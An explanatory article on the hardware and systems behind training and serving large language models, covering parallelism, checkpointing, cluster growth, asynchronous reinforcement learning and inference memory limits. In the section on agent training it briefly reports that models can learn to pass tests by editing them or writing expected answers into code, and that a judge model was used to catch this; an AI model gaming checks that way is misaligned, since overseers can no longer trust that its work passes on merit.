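Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across chips. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The chips do not communicate in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they add up their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. The amount of data they send depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each chip has processed. The program can send the gradients of one layer while the chip computes those of the next, which avoids much of the communication delay. The drawback is that each chip needs enough memory for the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100 can hold at most 5 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results.

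Sharded data parallelism, also called ZeRO or FSDP, removes that limit. Each chip still processes its own share of the batch, but it permanently stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Just before a layer runs, the chips exchange their slices of its weights, use the complete layer and then discard the slices they do not own. According to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, also from How To Scale Your Model, this adds traffic to the forward pass but leaves the balance between arithmetic and communication the same as in plain data parallelism.

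Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices into pieces. Each chip multiplies by its own piece, so no chip has the layer's full output, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. A chip cannot start the next multiplication until this data arrives. Operators therefore mostly keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest. According to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference, the H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second in total, or 450 in each direction, which is nine times the 50 that a standard InfiniBand network card carries in each direction between servers.

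Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Text passes through the groups in order, and the chips send only the intermediate results at the boundary between one group and the next. This is little traffic, so the groups can be in different servers. However, the last group is idle at the beginning of a step, and the first is idle in the middle, while it waits for the backward pass to return. Engineers call these gaps bubbles and shorten them by splitting the batch into small portions and overlapping them. In DeepSeek-V3's training, bubbles still took up 2.06 seconds of each 20-second step, about 10%, although DeepSeek had designed its schedule to reduce them.

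Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a routing step chooses a few of them for each token. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back, so every chip may need to send data to every other chip twice per layer. Using only a few experts per token greatly reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as many FLOP per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

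Large runs combine these methods, and the 100-billion-parameter example shows why. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each of the 10,000 chips gets 400 tokens, which it can process in about 0.7 seconds. The 16-bit gradients total 200 gigabytes, and with data parallelism alone, each chip has to send about twice that. This takes 8 seconds over one InfiniBand card, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If 128 chips instead share one copy of the model through tensor and pipeline parallelism, each has to exchange gradients for only 1/128 of the weights, which means sending about 3 gigabytes in 0.06 seconds. The chips that share a copy also send one another intermediate results, but much of that traffic can go over NVLink.

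How To Scale Your Model reaches the same conclusion for Llama 3 70B on 8,960 TPUs. A batch of 4 million tokens leaves each TPU with 468 tokens, but data parallelism alone needs at least 850 per TPU to keep the arithmetic units busy. Splitting each matrix over four TPUs solves the problem. Foreman advises adding methods only when memory limits require it, starting with data parallelism, then sharding, then tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

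### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

The example also shows why 20,000 chips do not train a model twice as fast as 10,000. With the same batch, each chip processes half as many tokens, so its arithmetic takes half as long, but the gradients it sends are the same size. Communication that could finish during 0.7 seconds of arithmetic may not finish during 0.35 seconds, and the chips would then have to wait for it.

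A developer can avoid this by doubling the batch as well, but only up to a point. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Once the noise is nearly gone, more text per step hardly improves the update, and the model needs almost as many steps as before. This begins at what Foreman calls the critical batch size. Up to that size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps, so extra chips shorten training with little increase in total chip time. Beyond it, the speed-up levels off and training can become unstable. Public supercomputer programmes favour jobs on about 2,000 servers, which can push a modest model's batch beyond this size.

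The chips also work in lockstep, so one slow GPU or congested link delays the rest, and a bigger cluster has more parts that can be slow. DeepSeek reached 39 to 44% of peak 16-bit speed on 2,048 GPUs, depending on whether the count of operations includes the half of the attention matrix that the model ignores. But it did much of its arithmetic at the faster 8-bit precision, so its real utilisation was lower.

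Failures reduce utilisation further, and they too become more frequent with size.

### Failures and checkpoints

A GPU that breaks down can stop the entire job, because the others need its results. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance. That is one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. GPUs alone would fail less often, since *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures for most of them at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. The network, host servers, disks and software cause other interruptions. According to Alibaba figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, which together with switch crashes interrupts a large job once or twice a month.

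Engineers protect a run with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data. After a failure, the program reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the training done since it was saved. A checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter. Foreman's team at Argonne measured 232 gigabytes for a 20-billion-parameter model, and the 100-billion-parameter model would need about 1.2 terabytes. Saving the smaller checkpoint stopped training for 23.6 seconds, and reloading it took about a minute.

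Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes more work after each failure. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, gives a formula for the best interval:

*T*c = *T*s + √(*T*s² + 2*T*s(*T*f + *T*r))

Here *T*s is the time to save, *T*f the time between failures and *T*r the time to restart. The paper also cites evidence that *T*f is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs once a job uses more than 32. The table applies the formula to Meta's failure rate, with 24 seconds to save and an assumed ten minutes to restart. The last column adds up the time spent saving, restarting and repeating half an interval of work after each failure.

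| Chips | Time between interruptions | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 50 minutes | 2% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 16 minutes | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 37% |

The ten-minute restart causes most of the lost time in the last row. Restarting is slow partly because the chips have to set up their communication links again, and *FFTrainer* cites a measurement of 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. Very large clusters therefore need software that restarts training much faster or continues it without the broken server. *SPARe* and *FFTrainer* both propose such systems.

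Storage can also be the bottleneck. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that checkpoints take 12 to 43% of training time, and that saving to remote storage can take 30 to 40 minutes every three hours. The paper argues for a different way of saving, which is a reason to emphasize these delays. But *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a record of 73 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, also found that storage could not keep up with the chips, and concluded that operators should plan storage and chips together.

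Foreman's team reduced the pause for its 20-billion-parameter model from 23.6 to 5.4 seconds by copying the checkpoint to the servers' ordinary memory and writing it out in the background while training continued. On 512 or more servers, the first version of this method put so much traffic on the network that it interfered with communication between the chips and crashed the job. The team fixed this by limiting how many servers write at once.

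Finding a failure can take longer than repairing it. On 23 May 2026, one of the team's jobs on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer stopped producing output after step 37, without any error message. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced a server chosen by guesswork and restarted the job seconds later. The job then reached step 296 before its time slot ended. The team reserves spare servers, for example 522 servers in total for a job that uses 512.

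Some faults do not stop the job. Error-correcting memory catches most flipped bits, but it can miss several at once, and it does not check the arithmetic. If one chip calculates a wrong gradient, the next exchange passes the error on to every copy of the model. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

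A run can also fail when all the hardware works. Foreman's team tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model with several optimisers, and three of them failed within 14 steps because gradients or related values overflowed. One of these attempts used about 6,100 server-hours. Foreman attributes the failures to the 16-bit number format at that model size rather than to poor settings.

### A model designed around weaker links

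DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. The H800 has the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, but its NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The H800's links within a server are therefore only about four times as fast as its InfiniBand card, compared with nine times for the H100. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek adapted the model and software to this hardware.

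DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training because that method depends most on NVLink. Instead, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. They also wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, in which each GPU sends data for one portion of the batch while computing another. To make up for the weaker NVLink, each server has eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU.

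The model's design also reduces traffic. Each layer with experts has 256 of them, and the router picks eight for each token. If those eight were in eight different servers, the GPU would have to send the token over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups of 32, put each group in one server, and restricted the router to at most four groups per token. A GPU sends the token to each of those servers once, and NVLink delivers it to the other GPUs there that need it. This at least halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, but it limits which combinations of experts a token can use.

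DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for much of the training, which halves the data that a chip sends when it passes tokens to experts. When the H800's tensor cores add up 8-bit products, they keep only 13 bits of the fraction, so small errors accumulate. The engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, which keeps the values in a range that 8 bits can represent. They tested this on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the main run, and lost less than 0.25% in accuracy compared with 16 bits. They also designed a number format based on logarithms that was more accurate than standard 8-bit numbers, but abandoned it because converting to and from it took too long on the H800.

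The InfiniBand cards that connect a cluster's servers usually all belong to one network, which needs a third layer of switches beyond about 2,000 GPUs. DeepSeek instead built eight separate networks, one for each GPU position in a server, so that two layers would be enough for up to 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this design costs $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for three layers. Training ran at about the same speed as on a conventional network (272.8 versus 272.5 billion tokens per day), so the benefit is lower cost. DeepSeek had only about 2,000 GPUs, which it blames on regulation, and never tried the design at the size where it would save the most.

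These workarounds used up to 20 of each GPU's processing blocks for communication instead of arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for separate circuits to handle it. There is no comparison run on H100s, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much the weaker links slowed its training. But DeepSeek's utilisation is close to the 40% that How To Scale Your Model assumes for a well-run TPU cluster, which suggests that clever design made up for most of the slowdown, at least on 2,048 GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model made this easier because it needs so little arithmetic per token. A dense model of similar quality would have needed a much larger cluster.

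### The largest clusters

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI with 200,000 H100s and H200s. The hardware was worth about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues calculate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months in that period, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally.

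Growth has since sped up. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The last four rows of the table are Epoch AI's projections, based on construction plans.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 100,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
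| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI also expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to do so in November. If both stayed on schedule, at least three sites now have about a million or more.

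At 35% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents would in theory pretrain the 100-billion-parameter model in about seven hours, but no developer could achieve this because each chip would have only four tokens of a 4-million-token batch to work on. A site of this size suits much larger models or several jobs at once. Colossus 2 has three users (SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic), so no single run can use all of its capacity. Newer chips also help, because a million H100-equivalents is only about 440,000 B200s, which leaves fewer parts that can fail and less data to send between servers for the same arithmetic.

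Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to limit the growth of single sites before the supply of chips or money did. If the trend up to 2025 continued, the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought companies might respond by splitting one training run across several sites. Gradients would then have to travel between cities, over links with far less bandwidth per chip than those inside a data centre.

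## Reinforcement learning: generating data and training in one loop

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet good at completing tasks. Developers make it better at this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which some chips run the model to generate attempts at tasks and others update its weights. These two jobs place different demands on the hardware.

### The loop step by step

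First, the program picks a task, such as a math problem or a software bug to fix. Chips running the current model generate a group of attempts at it, often 16, called rollouts.

A checker then scores each attempt. For mathematics, a few lines of code can compare the final answer with the correct one. For software, the checker runs a set of tests. If no program can score the attempt, another model does, and that model also needs accelerators.

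Next, the training chips update the weights. They run each attempt through a forward and a backward pass, as in pretraining, but they multiply its gradient by the difference between its score and the group's average. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the multiplier is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. This is the core of GRPO, a widely used method with many variants.

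Finally, the program copies the new weights to the chips that generate, and the loop starts again.

### Why most of the chips generate

Training on an attempt takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, 6 FLOP per weight and token compared with 2. Generating it still takes more chip time, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of generation. If the training chips reach 30% of their peak speed and the generating chips 3%, the chip time per weight and token is proportional to 6/0.30 = 20 for training and 2/0.03 = 67 for generation, so about 77% of the chips have to generate attempts.

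The largest well-documented run has a similar split. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them per token. Its RL system used up to 8,576 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, and the ratio varied between 3.9 and 5.4 to one. Small clusters can be split differently. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GB300s, which were split evenly mainly because each half needed enough memory to hold the model.

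The chips that generate data also process a lot of input, because a model that uses tools has to process each result before it continues. Stored intermediate results, called the KV cache, normally save the chips from reprocessing earlier text, but those results become out of date when the weights change. In the Beam run, more than 94% of the input came from the cache, but for much of the run the chips still processed more uncached text than they generated.

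To the hardware, all this looks like serving customers, and only the chips that share one copy of the model need fast links.

Estimates of the whole loop's efficiency are still guesswork. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For RL, their March 2026 article gives two ranges, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix on their simulation settings. At the geometric mean of each range, the same amount of arithmetic needs 2.3 times as many chip-hours in RL as in pretraining with the first RL range, and about seven times as many with the second.

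### Agents and their test environments

Developers increasingly train models as agents that work through tasks in many steps. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to produce its next step. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's commands from doing harm. Sandboxes run on ordinary CPU servers.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CPU clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and can start more than 500 per second. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. Reflection AI spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions because one cluster's control software could not create them fast enough. For a more modest project, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter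 agent takes 40 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs and 128 CPU workers.

While a sandbox compiles a program or runs its tests, the accelerator has nothing to do for that attempt, so operators give each chip many attempts at once. Reflection AI had up to 110,000 attempts in progress, or about 13 for each generating GPU at the largest size. A paused attempt keeps its place in the system, and the chip's memory limits how many places there are.

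Scoring can also delay the accelerators. In experiments for *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), checking mathematics answers took so little computation that the researchers ran generation, scoring and training one after another. For programming and tool use, running the code took most of the scoring time, so they used CPUs to score finished attempts while the GPUs generated new ones.

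A model may learn to pass the tests by editing them or by writing the expected answers into its code. Reflection AI therefore ran a separate judge model over the attempts that passed and gave any that cheated a score of zero for correctness.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In a synchronous loop, training starts only when every attempt in the batch is complete. Attempts vary greatly in length, so most chips finish early and wait. Slides on *AReaL*, a system discussed below, give the example of a batch in which one attempt takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. A chip that finishes after ten minutes and gets no new work is idle for the remaining 110 minutes, or 92% of the time.

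Agents make this worse. The median attempt in the Beam run took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included an attempt of more than six hours. Waiting for that attempt would have held up the whole cluster for 30 times the median duration. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on the Chinese model of that name, likewise describes severe idle time with synchronous training on long agent tasks.

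An asynchronous design divides the chips into two pools. The generating chips start a new attempt as soon as they finish one and put each result in a buffer. The training chips take a batch from the buffer whenever it holds enough results, update the weights and send them to the generating chips. If the operator sizes the pools well, neither has to wait for the other.

This has two drawbacks. The generating chips need their own copy of the weights while the training chips change theirs, which takes extra memory, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The more serious drawback is staleness, meaning that an older version of the model made the attempts the training chips are using. The usual update rules assume that the attempts came from the current model or one very close to it, and they can push the weights in the wrong direction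 when that is not true. In the Beam run, the tokens came from a model that was on average five versions old.

Developers can limit staleness, but a strict limit brings back the waiting. *Laminar* (2025) adds that the best limit can change during training, so a setting that works early on may later make training slow or unstable.

### AReaL: an asynchronous system in detail

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), mainly from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, compared the two designs directly in *AREAL*. They had a cluster of 64 servers with eight H800s each. In each run, they gave three quarters of the chips to generation, after early tests showed that an even split was slower.

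A controller decides when to start new attempts. It allows one only if

⌊(*N* − 1)/*B*⌋ ≤ *i* + *η*

where *N* is the number of attempts started so far, including the new one, *B* is the number in a training batch, *i* is the current version of the weights, and *η* is the maximum staleness. The left side is the number of the batch that will use the new attempt, if the training chips take the oldest attempts first. The rule therefore keeps generation from running more than *η* versions ahead. With batches of 2,048 attempts, an *η* of 8 and the weights at version 10, the controller can start up to 38,912 attempts before it has to pause.

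When new weights arrive, the generating chips stop partway through their attempts, load the weights, recompute the KV cache and continue. Compared with letting attempts finish first, this raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. One attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

AReaL corrects for this in the update rule. The standard method, PPO, keeps each update close to the model that generated the attempts, which pulls the new weights backwards if that model is old. AReaL instead keeps the update close to the most recent version, and multiplies each token's contribution by the recent version's probability for that token divided by the old version's. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times as much.

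The table compares AReaL with a synchronous version of the same program. Both ran for the same number of training steps on the same number of servers. For the two smaller models, the scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For the two larger ones, they are percentages on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model size (parameters) | H800s | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
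|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 192 | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 256 | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.2 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 384 | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.6 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The asynchronous version was much faster at about the same quality. The gain is smaller against verl, a synchronous program from another team. Verl would have needed 33.6 hours for the smallest model and 46.4 for the largest, making AReaL 2.3 and 1.5 times as fast, respectively. None of these tasks involved long tool use, where attempts vary more and an asynchronous design should help more. *MOLT* (2026), about a newer program for training agents, reports a 2.4-fold speed-up.

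Fu and colleagues also tested how much staleness the small model could tolerate. With a limit of four versions, its AIME score fell from 42.0 to 23.3 under the ordinary update rule but was 42.2 under the corrected rule. Without a limit, even the corrected rule reached only 36.9. The scores are noisy (the ordinary rule did better with a limit of eight than with four), but the system clearly needs both the limit and the correction. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), several newer update rules also allow useful training on stale attempts, as long as they restrain extreme updates.

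### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Beam is one of the few recent models for which outsiders can compare the compute used in pretraining and RL. Pretraining used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. RL used about 10,500 for around four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. On these figures, RL took 69% of the combined chip-hours.

RL's share of the arithmetic could be much lower. Pretraining Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula in the previous section. RL would match that if its chips averaged about 6% of their peak, which is within both of Denain and Wu's ranges. RL may therefore have done several times as much arithmetic as pretraining, or only a fraction as much.

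Other evidence is weaker. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training, which is mostly RL, used more compute than pretraining the underlying model, but gives no figures. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from RL and other post-training. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, which could lower RL's share again.

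Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a broad shift from scaling pretraining to scaling RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* is more cautious, because there is little public data on how RL scales and RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. RL went from a small final step to a major use of chips in some 2026 models, but nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of chip use goes to RL in those companies' models.

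### Weaker and distant chips

In RL, unlike in pretraining, only the training chips have to exchange gradients at every step. Each attempt at a task is independent of the others, so groups of generating chips can be far apart. They send back small amounts of text and receive new weights, which are large but can arrive a little late.

Cursor used this in training Composer 2, a coding model with about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about a terabyte, which takes 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But each RL update changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent a compressed record of the changes, which was a few gigabytes. Five gigabytes take four seconds to send over the same connection. After every step, the training cluster uploaded this record to ordinary cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe, which had no direct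 link to the training cluster, downloaded the record, rebuilt the weights and generated the attempts. The work was decentralised only in location, since Cursor and its partner Fireworks AI ran it in professional data centres and the weight updates still took place on a tightly connected cluster.

Generation also suits weaker chips, because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips in inference, but eight to ten in frontier training. A developer with both kinds can therefore get more out of them by generating on the Ascends and training on the GB300s. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) adapts asynchronous RL to clusters with mixed GPU types.

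Using different chips for generation and training takes care because they have to calculate nearly the same numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Cursor and Reflection AI record which experts each token went to during generation and use the same ones in training. Cursor also found that a faster, approximate way of converting numbers to 4 bits made training fail after about a hundred steps.

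Independent generation also makes failures less disruptive. Reflection AI recorded 99 failures during its large RL run, and only about 16% hit the training chips and forced a restart of the whole job. Most of the others affected a group of generating chips, which the system could repair or replace while the rest kept working. When one fault took down several racks, the run lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch. Beam's pretraining, by contrast, had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days, and after a typical restart, all 6,144 GPUs took about an hour to return to nearly full speed.

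## Inference: why running a model strains memory more than arithmetic

Chips that run models for customers, like those that generate attempts in reinforcement learning, spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Engineers have found many ways to shorten the wait or spread it across users, but each has drawbacks.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before it predicts the next.

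The attention step connects the two phases. In every layer, the chip computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to measure how relevant each one is, then adds up their values, weighted by relevance. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The chip can therefore compute them once and keep them in memory, in the KV cache.

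During prefill, the chip runs all the tokens of the prompt through the layers together, saves their keys and values in a cache, and predicts the first token of the answer. During decode, it runs only the newest token through the layers and reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens. It adds the newest token's key and value to the cache, predicts the next token, and repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

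A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters needs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token of the prompt. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes an H100 0.7 seconds at peak speed. Without a KV cache, the chip would have to repeat all of that work for every token of the answer.

Prefill uses the arithmetic units well. The chip reads the weights from HBM once, in about 21 milliseconds, and uses them for all 10,000 tokens, so the arithmetic takes more than 30 times as long as the reading. Arithmetic is the bottleneck for any prompt longer than about 300 tokens. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, compare prefill to training for this reason in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

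### One user on one chip

Decode is different because the chip needs every weight for every new token but uses it only once. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM. The 50 megabytes of on-chip memory are far too small to keep the weights close to the arithmetic units, so the chip reads all 70 gigabytes again for each token:

- reading the weights: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 21 milliseconds
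- arithmetic: 2 × 70 billion FLOP ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s = 0.07 milliseconds

One user therefore gets about 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not generate tokens any faster.

Forty-eight tokens a second is about 36 words a second, so the answer appears faster than people can read it. But many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take three and a half minutes at this speed. Generation is also expensive, at almost $12 per million tokens if a chip costs $2 an hour.

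### Sharing each read of the weights

The usual way to reduce memory reads per token is batching, in which the chip reads the weights once to compute the next token of several conversations. The H100 would reach its balance point of about 295 inputs only if memory had room for that many conversations and reading their caches took no time.

Both conditions fail because each conversation has its own KV cache. Patel and Singh give a formula for its size:

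2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

For every token, the model stores a key and a value in each key-value head. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, every token takes up 327,680 bytes, and a 10,000-token conversation takes up 3.3 gigabytes. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 can hold three such conversations, with almost no room for the software.

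The chip also has to read all of these caches at every step. If *W* is the size of the weights, *C* the size of one conversation's cache, *b* the number of conversations and *B* the memory bandwidth, then

time per token = (*W* + *b* × *C*) / *B*

The table applies this to 10,000-token conversations at the H100's bandwidth. The last three rows require more memory than the H100 has, so they describe a hypothetical chip with the same bandwidth but more memory.

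| Conversations | Memory needed | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 22 ms | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 80 GB | 24 ms | 42 | 126 |
| 10 | 103 GB | 31 ms | 33 | 326 |
| 30 | 168 GB | 50 ms | 20 | 597 |
| 100 | 398 GB | 119 ms | 8 | 842 |

Batching three conversations slows each user only slightly and cuts the price of a million tokens to about $4.40. Larger batches help less and less, because each conversation adds about a millisecond of memory reads per token that the others can't share. Total output therefore cannot exceed about 1,020 tokens per second, or 7% of what the arithmetic units could handle. Patel and Singh argue more generally that bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size.

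Shorter conversations are much cheaper to serve. At 1,000 tokens each, 30 fit in the same 10 gigabytes, and the H100 generates about 1,260 tokens per second in total, which lowers the price to 44 cents per million. More memory also lets a chip serve more conversations at once. Nvidia's B200, with 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second, has room for 37 of the 10,000-token conversations and generates about 1,550 tokens per second. That is 12 times the H100's output at that length, while the B200's arithmetic is 2.3 times as fast.

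Operators have to choose between serving many users cheaply and serving each one quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares the two extremes using results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for a rack of Nvidia's newest GPUs, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 tokens per second, and nine out of ten waited at most 0.2 seconds for the first token. With 1,536 requests, the rack's total output was 61 times as high, but each user received only 32 tokens per second, and the wait rose to as much as 9.2 seconds. Vendors like to advertise the higher total, but a more useful measure is goodput, the number of requests per second that a system completes within set time limits.

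### Keeping old conversations

At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history again with a little new text at the end. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the chip only needs to process the new text. If the operator had to move the cache from HBM to DRAM or flash, the server copies it back when the agent sends its next request. According to SemiAnalysis, operators also send each request to the server that already holds its cache.

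How much this saves depends on how much of the text the model has already processed. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius replayed recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300 GPUs for eight hours at a time, with 512 sessions active. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server generated 3.7 times as many tokens when it could keep caches in shared flash storage as with HBM alone. Without the flash, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier processing. WEKA sells such storage, and coding agents are an unusually favourable case because they reuse so much text.

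### Smaller weights and smaller caches

Quantisation, which means storing the weights in fewer bits, reduces both the time per token and the memory the model takes up. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 gigabytes. A single user's speed doubles to about 96 tokens per second, and the H100 has room for 13 of the 10,000-token conversations instead of three. Together, the 13 conversations receive about 560 tokens per second, 4.5 times the total at 8 bits.

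Quantising a model's weights reduces its accuracy, and programs for doing it limit the loss in different ways. GPTQ estimates how the error in one weight affects the result and adjusts the other weights to compensate. It can quantise a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. AWQ finds the small fraction of weights that matter most and protects them. Patel and Singh describe the loss of accuracy at three or four bits as minimal.

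Model designers can also make the KV cache smaller. In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. GPT-3, which uses this design, would need 618 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, more than its 350 gigabytes of weights. Llama 3 70B arranges its heads in groups of eight that share one set of keys and values, so its cache at that length is 43 gigabytes. DeepSeek's models store only a compressed version of the keys and values. According to Patel and Singh, this makes the cache about a tenth as large as in the original design, at similar or better quality, but it complicates the model.

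Chipmakers have begun to build cache compression into hardware. Amazon's Trainium4 has a number format that made the cache 3.5 times smaller in the company's own tests without reducing quality, according to *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. That would shrink the 10,000-token conversation in the example above from 3.3 to about 0.9 gigabytes.

### Mixture-of-experts models and large racks

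DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it reads only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, about half as many as the 70-billion-parameter model. But the chips must hold every expert in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone require nine H100s.

Batching works less well with mixture-of-experts models. If eight of 256 experts process each token, an expert receives on average one token in 32. In a batch of 32 conversations, an expert typically handles a single token, so the chip reads that expert's weights for just one token. To share each read among 30 tokens, the operator needs about 1,000 conversations at once and enough memory for their caches.

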